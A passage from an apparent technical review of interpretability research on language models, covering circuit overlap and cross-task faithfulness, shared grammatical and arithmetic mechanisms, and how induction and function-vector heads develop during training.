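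A transformer's later layers read only the sum of earlier outputs in the residual stream. This may be why a trained edit works on many different heads, since it can use any of them to add a vector that pushes the model towards truthful answers. A successful edit shows that the head can influence later layers enough to change the answers, but it doesn't show that the head has anything to do with truthfulness in the unedited model.

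Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the layers where causal tests locate a fact are not the best layers to edit in order to change it. Finding where a model normally does something therefore doesn't necessarily show where researchers can most easily change it.

An edit is better evidence when it could easily have failed. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California that the model had activated on another prompt. Nobody had trained the replacement to produce "Sacramento", so the prediction that it would do so could easily have been wrong. A trained edit is much less likely to fail, because training adjusts it until it succeeds, so it should be compared with edits trained the same way at other locations. For a graft, this would mean fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen neurons on the same task and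 checking whether grafting those transfers the skill just as well.

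## Comparing the circuits of different skills

Besides changing the model through ablation or editing, researchers can test a skill by comparing the circuits they have already found for different tasks. If subject–verb agreement and pronoun agreement both draw on a general grasp of grammar, their circuits should have more in common with each other than with a circuit for arithmetic. Two circuits can be similar because they share edges or because one can do the other's task. Circuits that are similar in one way are often not similar in the other, and neither kind of similarity is enough to show that a model uses one skill for both tasks.

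### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Cross-task faithfulness is a circuit's faithfulness score on a task other than its own. To test circuit B on task A, researchers run the usual faithfulness test for task A, with A's prompts and scores, but keep B's edges intact instead of A's.

Suppose circuits A and B have 100 edges each and share 10, so their IoU is 10/190, or about 0.05. On task A, the full model scores 4.0 and the corrupted model scores −2.0. Circuit A scores 3.4, so its faithfulness is 5.4/6.0 = 0.90. If the ten shared edges form the main route to the answer, circuit B might do task A almost as well, scoring 2.8 for a cross-task faithfulness of 4.8/6.0 = 0.80. Conversely, two circuits might share 90 of their 100 edges, an IoU of 0.82, and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks the other's only link to the output.

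*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) found both patterns in a small transformer trained to edit strings of symbols. The paper looked for a circuit of neurons for each of ten operations. The circuit for repeating a string twice could also copy a string once, with 90% accuracy, although its overlap (IoU) with the copying circuit was only 0.27. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last items, and moving its first item to the end overlapped more with one another, with IoUs between 0.36 and 0.42, but none of them got more than 27% of the strings right on another's task.

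The same study shows that a cross-task score can mislead when two tasks share part of their answers. On the swapping task, the copying circuit scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 means its output probabilities match the full model's. Copying A B C D gives A B C D and swapping gives D B C A, so a circuit that can only copy still gets the middle of the string right. When the researchers scored only the positions where the two tasks' answers differ, the copying circuit scored 0.01.

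### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar, word forms and word choice. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things, such as reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. Some neuroscientists think the brain's language network handles only formal competence. Hanna and colleagues used circuits to investigate whether language models have a similar division.

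They chose five tasks of each kind:

- Formal: subject–verb agreement, agreement of "he" and "she" with a gendered noun, negative polarity items (words like "ever" that need a negation or a similar context), categories, and the wug test.
- Functional: the indirect-object task, tracking which object is in which box, recalling the colours of objects, naming a later year, and naming capitals. They also tested the reverse of the last task, naming the country for a capital.

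The study covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each model and task, the researchers used 500 examples to rank the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
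| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The median IoU over all pairs was 0.11, well above the roughly 0.015 expected for two random sets that each contain 3% of the edges. But random edges are a weak baseline, because a working circuit has to connect the input to the output. We would also need to know how much two circuits for the same task overlap before calling 0.11 low.

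Formal circuits overlap only slightly more with each other than with functional ones, which gives little support to the idea of a single formal network. The circuits for a few functional tasks overlap much more, with an IoU of 0.43 between the two tasks about capitals and an average of 0.27 among the indirect-object, box and colour tasks.

A difference in size between two circuits limits how high their IoU can be. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average and the colour circuit 3.00%, and the IoU of circuits of those sizes can't exceed 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another circuit contains. Large circuits contained many of the edges of small ones, whatever the kind of task. Functional circuits did not contain the formal circuits as a whole, so a functional circuit doesn't seem to be a grammar circuit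 with something added.

Cross-task faithfulness separates formal from functional tasks better, but the values are small. A typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, and less on a functional one. Clustering gives clearer evidence. The researchers scored every circuit on each task, then grouped the tasks with similar scores across circuits. All five formal tasks formed one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. When the researchers clustered by IoU instead, the later-year task joined a group of formal tasks, and the categories task joined the indirect-object, box and colour tasks.

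The analysis was repeated with circuits of whole components and of single neurons. The circuits' overlap again showed no sign of a formal network, but cross-task faithfulness separated the formal tasks more clearly than before. These circuits were much larger, though, and the component circuits included around a quarter of the model.

### The MLP backbone

Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, and almost all the edges common to every circuit ran from one MLP to another. These edges spanned the full depth of the model, so they aren't just an early stage that recognises words. Hanna and colleagues call them an "MLP backbone" and leave open what it does. A model may need it to process any text, in which case its presence in two circuits is not evidence of a shared skill. This possibility fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits made up mostly of MLPs were not specific to their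 tasks.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the backbone drives most of the overlap, but their numbers don't fit this well. Leaving out the backbone removed at least half of every circuit, yet the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The removed edges also can't all have been common to every circuit. The smallest circuit has 0.71% of the model's edges and the largest has 3.00%, so edges common to every circuit make up at most about a quarter of the largest, even though at least half of that circuit was removed. Presumably the researchers also removed other edges attached to the MLPs, and many of these edges differ between tasks. If so, all the circuits use the same MLPs but connect them differently.

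### The case for cross-task faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of similar mechanisms, and in one respect better than overlap. IoU, the overlap measure, counts crucial and marginal edges equally. Ideally, a measure would weight each edge by its effect in both tasks, but EAP-IG is better at ranking edges than at estimating the size of their effects. Running one task's circuit on another task doesn't require those estimates, because the score drops more when the missing edges matter more to the task. Hanna and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people do two tasks at once, where a drop in performance suggests that both tasks need the same resources.

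This is a good argument against relying on overlap alone, but cross-task faithfulness also has biases. A circuit that contained the whole model would score 1 on every task, so large circuits have an advantage. In this study, the large circuits for categories and colours did best on other tasks. The box circuit was also large but did poorly, so size isn't the only influence. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can also score well because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. A high score also doesn't show whether the shared edges carry out one grammatical operation or just move some word to the end of the prompt.

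### Arithmetic with and without language

All ten main tasks use English prompts, so some of the overlap between formal and functional circuits might come from reading English. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without language, plain sums in Llama 3 and the repetition of random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits, close to the 0.11 for functional tasks in English, so the use of English explains little of the overlap.

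In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) controlled the prompts more closely. They compared ten tasks in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, with 500 pairs of prompts per task. In two of the tasks, the model has to solve the same sums, which are written in digits in one task and in words in the other. In a third, the model is given the sums in digits but only has to spell them out.

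Two more tasks test whether models use the same components to work out the structure of an arithmetic expression and of a sentence. In one, the model must identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it must find the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence, which is "students" in "many students study" but "study" in "students often study".

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with the top 2.5% of edges in each circuit. Each row is a circuit and each column is a task, so the diagonal gives each circuit's faithfulness on its own task.

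| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | First step | Main word | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| First step | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Main word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
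| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuit for sums in digits does sums in words about as well as the circuit for sums in words, and vice versa. The two tasks use different vocabulary but the same calculation, so this is good evidence that they share circuitry for arithmetic. The overlap between the two circuits, measured by intersection over union (IoU), was also relatively high.

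Kisako and colleagues conclude that models process language and arithmetic in largely separate circuits, which broadly agrees with Hanna and colleagues' results. But the separation is mostly in one direction. The arithmetic circuits recover none of the agreement task, while the agreement circuit recovers 0.24 of the sums written in digits, or 40% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for categories recovers 0.34 of these sums, compared with 0.58 for the arithmetic circuit.

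The spelling-out circuit is harder to explain. Its own task involves no calculation, but it recovers 0.48 of the sums in digits, or 80% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. Kisako and colleagues think that a circuit with 2.5% of the edges is larger than this task needs and so includes unrelated edges. When they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 for each task, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks, and language and arithmetic remained separate. This supports their explanation and shows how much cross-task scores can depend on the chosen circuit size.

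The circuits for parsing sums and sentences do poorly on each other's tasks (0.14 and 0.18), so these results don't suggest a shared ability to parse. The agreement circuit does better than the sentence-parsing circuit at finding the first step of a sum. This is probably because the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. For "6 + 2 * 5", the model only had to rank "2" above "6", which is easier than producing "2 * 5". When they scored whole answers, the agreement, pronoun and category circuits did worse on this task.

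The two parsing tasks sometimes clustered close together, even though neither task's circuit could do the other task. Tasks can therefore have similar lists of scores without sharing a mechanism, which is a reason for caution about Hanna and colleagues' clusters too.

In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for turning a spelled-out sum back into digits scored 1.14 on the sentence-parsing task, nearly as high as that task's own circuit (1.26). Writing digits seems unlikely to require sentence grammar, but both tasks require the model to find an item in an expression given in the prompt, and the circuits may share that function.

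### Shared mechanisms within grammar

A comparison within grammar can be more precise, because linguists have proposed that many sentence forms depend on the same relation. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) studied two such cases in Pythia and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

One skill was handling the filler–gap dependency, in which a word such as "who" fills the role of something missing later in the sentence. After "The man knows who the teacher liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is the object of "liked". After "The man knows that the teacher liked", the model has to supply an object, such as "her". The researchers used seven constructions of this kind, including questions and relative clauses. They also used eight contexts, such as negation, conditionals and superlatives, that allow the negative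 polarity items "any" and "ever".

They replaced each component's signal with its signal from the contrasting sentence and measured how much this changed the odds of one continuation over the other. For example, if the odds of a full stop over "her" fall from 8:1 to 1:4, a factor of 32, the score is the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.5.

In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads in layers 7 and 9 mattered for all the filler–gap constructions. Early layers processed the filler, these heads carried the information to the verb, and later MLPs used it to produce the output. The pattern was different when the model had to recall which country a capital belongs to over a similar distance in the sentence. This makes it less likely that the heads carry any kind of information over that distance.

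Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism for negative polarity items, and the important components differed between contexts. Hanna and colleagues' circuit for these items came from sentences whose only relevant difference was a word like "no", so it may describe how models handle negation but not how they handle "ever" in questions or conditionals.

Kumon and Yanaka tested the filler–gap heads by multiplying the outputs of the three most important ones by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and measuring accuracy on BLiMP. Factors above 1 improved accuracy on filler–gap sentences or left it unchanged, including on types of gap they hadn't used to find the heads. The heads therefore contribute to more than the original prompts.

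Accuracy also rose for subject–verb agreement when another noun stood between the subject and the verb. It didn't noticeably improve for negative polarity items, quantifiers or islands (parts of a sentence that a filler can't be moved out of). Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track hierarchical structure more generally. The intervention is a better test of shared skill than overlap alone, because it helps with some kinds of grammar and not others. The heads are evidently not specific to filler–gap dependencies, but they don't seem to cover the rules about islands.

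### Distributed alignment search

When two constructions use the same head, the head might still represent the information differently in each. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a shared representation. Its simplest version learns one direction, a, in a component's output, and exchanges only the part of the signal that lies along it:

new output = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

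Here f(b) is the component's output on the sentence the model is processing, f(s) is its output on the contrasting sentence, and a is a vector of length one. Training adjusts a until the exchange makes the model give the contrasting sentence's continuation. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers train a on all but one construction and then try it on the one they left out. If the exchange still works, that construction probably encodes the information along the same direction as the others.

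Because DAS learns the direction through training, the direction can also depend on accidental features of the training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka therefore tested DAS on sentences with new words and new templates. Its scores dropped considerably, while the scores from replacing whole signals stayed about the same. They conclude that DAS had overfitted, and that researchers should test any trained method on sentences unlike those in its training data.

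However, replacing a head's whole output can show only that the same head carries the relevant information in several constructions. DAS tests whether the representation is also the same, but its weaker performance on new sentences leaves this uncertain. Researchers could test for a shared representation without training by taking the important heads' outputs from a question, inserting them while the model processes a relative clause, and checking whether the model then expects a gap.

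### Combining circuits

If a model builds complex skills from simpler ones, combining two circuits might produce an ability that neither has alone. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by keeping every neuron in either of two circuits and fixing the rest at their average values from the first circuit's task. The table shows the percentage of strings that the model then got right. To "echo" a string is to copy it and then repeat its last item.

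| Neurons kept | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating circuit | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 |
| Reversing circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Both circuits | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 |

The combined circuit got 78% of the echo strings right, while its parts got 6% and 0%. But it reversed only 10% of strings, even though it contained every neuron of a circuit that reversed 96%. The effect of a set of neurons evidently depends on the values of the neurons outside it, and here those values came from the repeating task.

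Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the activations towards a state from which the model can do a task it already knows. The full model could already echo strings almost perfectly, so the combination may have restored that skill rather than built it from repeating and reversing. Adding the same number of neurons from outside both circuits would help show whether the reversing circuit has a special role.

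The overlap results don't clearly show reuse either. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copying circuit as largely embedded in the others, but each of the other circuits contained only 42% to 57% of the copying circuit's neurons. The circuit for putting the second of two strings first contained 52%, though it kept 39% of all the model's neurons active, so much of that overlap could be chance.

### Shared skills and shared formats

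Two tasks can also share a circuit because their prompts ask for the same kind of answer. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) studies discourse relations, the logical links between parts of a text. Its prompts give the model two possible endings to choose from. After "Bob is hungry, so", the model should choose "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it should choose "the canteen is closed".

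Miao and Kan first fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on discourse prompts, which raised its accuracy to about 80%, and then used EAP to find a circuit for each of 13 discourse relations. Most circuits reached a faithfulness of around 90% with about 0.2% of the model's edges. The circuit for the indirect-object task levelled off near 50%, and they take the difference as a sign that discourse needs skills of its own.

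But this 50% is the circuit's score divided by the full model's, which ignores the corrupted model's score. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the corrupted model −4. A circuit at 50% would then score 2, and the usual formula would give (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. On that assumption, a circuit for choosing between two names recovers three-quarters of the effect on discourse. Both tasks require the model to choose between two candidates in the prompt, so much of each discourse circuit may only make that choice.

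Miao and Kan also report that their circuits work on data from two other systems for classifying discourse relations, which shows that the circuits aren't tied to one set of texts. But Miao and Kan used the same prompt format and translated the other systems' relations into the original categories to choose contrasting connectives such as "so" and "however". The circuits may work on the new data because they respond to those words.

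To separate skill from format, researchers need some tasks that require the same operation in different formats and others that require different operations in the same format. Kisako and colleagues' sums in digits and in words are a good example of the first kind, and their spelling-out task, which reuses the same sums, comes close to the second. The high overlaps in Hanna and colleagues' study are weaker evidence for a shared skill, because the two tasks about capitals use the same names, and the answers in the indirect-object, box and colour tasks all appear earlier in the prompt.

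Researchers have made comparisons of this kind for only a few phenomena. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers. Most concerned formal matters such as agreement, parts of speech and sentence structure. Only 19% of the studies intervened on the model, and 69% looked only at English. When the reviewers tried to group the 140 studies of internal mechanisms by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to combine.

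Graichen and colleagues also found that models that do well on one part of BLiMP tend to do well on the others, and they take this to suggest a general syntactic ability. But larger models and models with more training data score higher overall, which could be because many separate mechanisms improve together. Kumon and Yanaka's results suggest that models share mechanisms across constructions for filler–gap dependencies but not for negative polarity items, so studying only one of these phenomena might have led them to overgeneralize.

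## Following skills through training

Comparing circuits in a finished model can show that two skills share parts, but not whether the model had to learn one skill before the other. To find out, researchers follow models through training. Some open models, including the Pythia family, come with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. If a skill appears at an earlier checkpoint than a circuit, something else must have produced the skill at that stage. If the two appear together, a third change might have caused both. Researchers also alter the training data or objective to suppress the circuit, then test whether the skill forms without it.

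Much of this work concerns in-context learning, the ability to perform a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers initially attributed this ability to induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared.

### The original case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and measured how much each one gained from context:

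token-loss difference = L_50 − L_500

A model's loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. The average loss is lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gap rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the right token is about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50 (as a geometric average). Induction heads formed in the same period. The gap stayed small in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads.

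To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it:

k′_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

The head learns s, a value between 0 and 1. A single layer can then find a token by the token before it, without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change learned to use context, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. This fits the induction account, although the change would also help any other mechanism that uses the preceding token.

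The evidence for large models was only correlational, since Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models and had as few as 15 checkpoints. They also suggested an alternative explanation, that models in this window might be learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction possible along with many other mechanisms.

Researchers can test the link more directly in a minimal transformer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes such a model's training with 19 quantities, three of which grow large and together form an induction head. When only those three could change, the loss fell in much the same way, but slightly sooner. Induction is therefore enough to explain learning in this model, though the model was built for a simple task with paired items and labels.

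### Function-vector heads

Other researchers found that a different kind of head, the function-vector head, matters for learning from examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Function-vector heads carry a compact signal for the task, here "name the capital". Adding that signal to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

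Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that induction would copy. The function-vector score takes three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts with correct examples of a task.
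2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing.
3. Insert the average output into the shuffled prompt and measure how much the right answer's probability rises.

Induction heads here are the top 2% of heads by induction score, and function-vector heads are the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related, since function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads did the same on the function-vector score.

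This relation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But some of those heads also had high function-vector scores, so in a second experiment they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either set had about the same effect.

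This is good evidence that larger models don't rely mainly on pure induction heads for these tasks. But the comparison favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention. Yin and Steinhardt tested accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used for scoring, so the result doesn't depend on particular tasks, but we should still expect heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks to matter for another. The exclusion rule also leaves intact any head that does both jobs, and such a head may depend on induction.

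*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) divided candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two families of rules, but the same heads could support correct answers in another task. If researchers remove a mixture of the two kinds, the effects can nearly cancel and make the heads look unimportant.

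### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues reached their conclusion using token-loss difference, while Yin and Steinhardt used few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with token-loss difference, the result changed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank in larger models.

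Repetition in ordinary text explains much of the disagreement. Names and phrases recur, so a model that can copy will predict many later tokens better than earlier ones. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same context. Token-loss difference includes these tokens in its average, while many few-shot tasks require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. When Şahin and colleagues left out the tokens that copying could predict, the sudden jump in token-loss difference disappeared.

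The two measures test different abilities, and neither is wrong. Induction heads still matter in larger models when the task requires recalling items in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, then repeated one word from the middle. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. Removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced this preference in those models, while removing random heads usually increased it. Llama and Qwen also had to repeat lists of 14 letters after seeing examples, and removing induction heads again did more harm than removing random heads.

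### From one kind of head to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared. Strong function-vector heads therefore can't explain the initial improvement.

Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. They favour the first, that induction is a stepping stone which training gradually replaces with a mechanism that works better. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that these heads combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall only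 because their attention has become more varied. If so, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores should do little harm, but it does a lot.

Even if a head changes roles, the first role may not have been necessary for the second. Training might convert an induction head only because one is available, and otherwise build the new mechanism elsewhere. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

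### Training with less copying

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, one in the ordinary way and one with a method called HAPAX. Under HAPAX, a token doesn't count towards the loss if it completes a two-token sequence that occurred earlier in the context. In "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Dursley", the model still reads the second "ley", but training doesn't reward it for predicting that token after "Durs".

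By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its heads put more than 80% of its attention where induction would, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Losing a third of the training signal doesn't explain this, because a model with the same number of tokens masked at random repeated random tokens correctly 93.5% of the time at step 5,000, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

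Şahin and colleagues then gave the models five examples of each of 34 tasks that call for new answers rather than copied ones. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. They therefore also tested the models with examples whose answers all differed from the right one. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
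|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model did about as well overall on the standard test and better when the answer was excluded. It acquired the ability at a similar point in training and still developed function-vector heads that mattered for these tasks.

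Excluding the answer can bias the test, though. If the task is to label reviews as positive or negative and the correct answer is "positive", every example must be labelled "negative". A model could reasonably infer that it should always answer "negative". On this task, the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model, which is worse at copying, rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. The tasks on word forms are better evidence because their answers seldom repeat. On turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, HAPAX scored 78.2% and the ordinary model 55.3% in both tests.

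Accuracy was much lower under HAPAX on tasks whose answers must be copied from the prompt. When the task was to pick the first of three items, accuracy was 94.9% in the ordinary model and 19.1% under HAPAX. The intervention therefore impaired copying without a comparable loss in the other kind of few-shot learning, which is strong evidence that the two can develop at least partly independently.

The method didn't remove induction completely, however. In a stricter version, the researchers also masked tokens similar to those that copying would predict, which lowered random repetition by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, below the ordinary model in both cases. The stricter model did better at translation and, with the answer excluded, on 16 of the 26 tasks with a significant difference. Because 52.5% of its tokens were masked, the lower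 average may come from the lost training signal rather than the loss of copying. We can't tell which without a model that has as many tokens masked at random.

The main comparison uses one training run of each kind. Şahin and colleagues report similar trends in two more runs and at 2.8 billion parameters. However, accuracy on many of the tasks is low, and more demanding kinds of in-context learning might depend on copying in a way that can't be observed in these models.

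### Training with more copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that helps them form should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted snippets into ordinary training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, half of the text sequences contained a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. In other versions, they reversed the second half of the snippet or varied the direction. They trained all models of the same size with the same amount of computation, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

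On standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text. That model also predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 compared with 14.9 for the models trained with snippets. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token, so lower is better.)

Sabry and Belz conclude that snippets reliably increase induction activity but don't make the model depend on it. However, the increase holds only for the two smaller model sizes. Among the heads examined at a billion parameters, 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, compared with six in the version with forward copying.

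For the second part, they removed the strongest induction heads in each layer. The table gives the percentage change in score on the simpler tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | With snippets, induction heads removed | With snippets, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
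| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The natural-text models lost the most each time. But if we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the 0.5-billion model trained with snippets depends more on induction heads (14.1 points) than the natural-text one does (10.4). Removing random heads also produced a gain of 17% in the smallest model, which suggests its results are noisy.

These losses may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that pure induction heads matter little. The simpler tasks include choosing an item from a list, which requires copying. Sabry and Belz also ranked heads by induction score alone, so some of the heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads. It is more certain that extra practice at copying didn't improve few-shot learning.

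### Grown and looped models

How much a model relies on induction heads can also depend on how developers build it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models based on a 36-layer design with 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model. The second was "grown" from four layers by repeatedly duplicating layers in the middle, with the copies then trained separately. The third was "looped", running one block of eight layers twice, so it needed only 28 distinct layers.

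Kapl and colleagues used Yin and Steinhardt's method of ablating either induction heads or function-vector heads while sparing the other kind. When they removed a large enough share of induction heads, few-shot performance and token-loss difference fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Even so, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three models.

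In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four layers. Two of those four were already strong before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descended from them. The growing procedure copied early induction heads throughout the model, which may be why later skills relied on them more.

The grown model also shows a problem with token-loss difference. It improved more than the ordinary model between the 50th and 500th tokens, but its predictions were worse than the ordinary model's until around the 1,000th. Its larger gain therefore reflects a worse start. Its few-shot results are more convincing, since it scored about seven percentage points higher on school maths problems when given eight examples.

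### Must the simpler skill come first?

Chen and colleagues' inclusiveness claim is that the paths of complex skills contain those of simpler ones. This could be true of a fully trained model even if the complex skill could have developed without the simpler one. The HAPAX results count against the stronger idea that a model needs a sudden burst of induction before it can learn tasks from examples. They leave open whether it needs a weaker form of induction, or the previous-token heads that induction depends on.

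HAPAX doesn't target previous-token heads, and Şahin and colleagues note that a model may learn these for other reasons, such as joining tokens into words. They took the output of layer 4 from an ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer had previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest induction score among the untrained model's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it suggests that some untrained heads already tend towards induction when the information they need is available. Induction may come early because it is easy to learn and helps predict so many tokens, rather than because later skills require it.

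A model may still reuse induction heads when it has them, as the heads that change roles in Pythia suggest. Ye and colleagues' function-induction heads resemble ordinary induction heads, which could also be due to reuse during training, or training could have produced a similar mechanism twice. To find out which, researchers would have to trace the heads through checkpoints or train a model without ordinary induction heads.

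### Agreement after it has been learned

A circuit can also change after the model has learned the skill. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M that started from different random weights. The test sentences had a phrase between the subject and the verb, such as "to the cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", and a model had to prefer the right verb for both the singular and the plural version.

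At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 1B got 99.0% right and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

The circuit kept changing during training. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 were almost entirely responsible for carrying the subject's number to the verb at step 2,000. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important and remained so. Neurons that had sent their information through one of the layer-15 heads gradually began sending it through the layer-13 head instead. None of the 11 models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

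The number of neurons needed at the subject to account for at least half of the effect on agreement also tended to fall, although not steadily. Yao and colleagues counted 42 in Pythia 1B at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the count rose sharply when training became unstable. Many of the same neurons remained important throughout, so the later circuit was partly a reorganisation of the earlier one.

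For the final Pythia 1B, the researchers assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and the layer-13 head. They tested it with two scores:

necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

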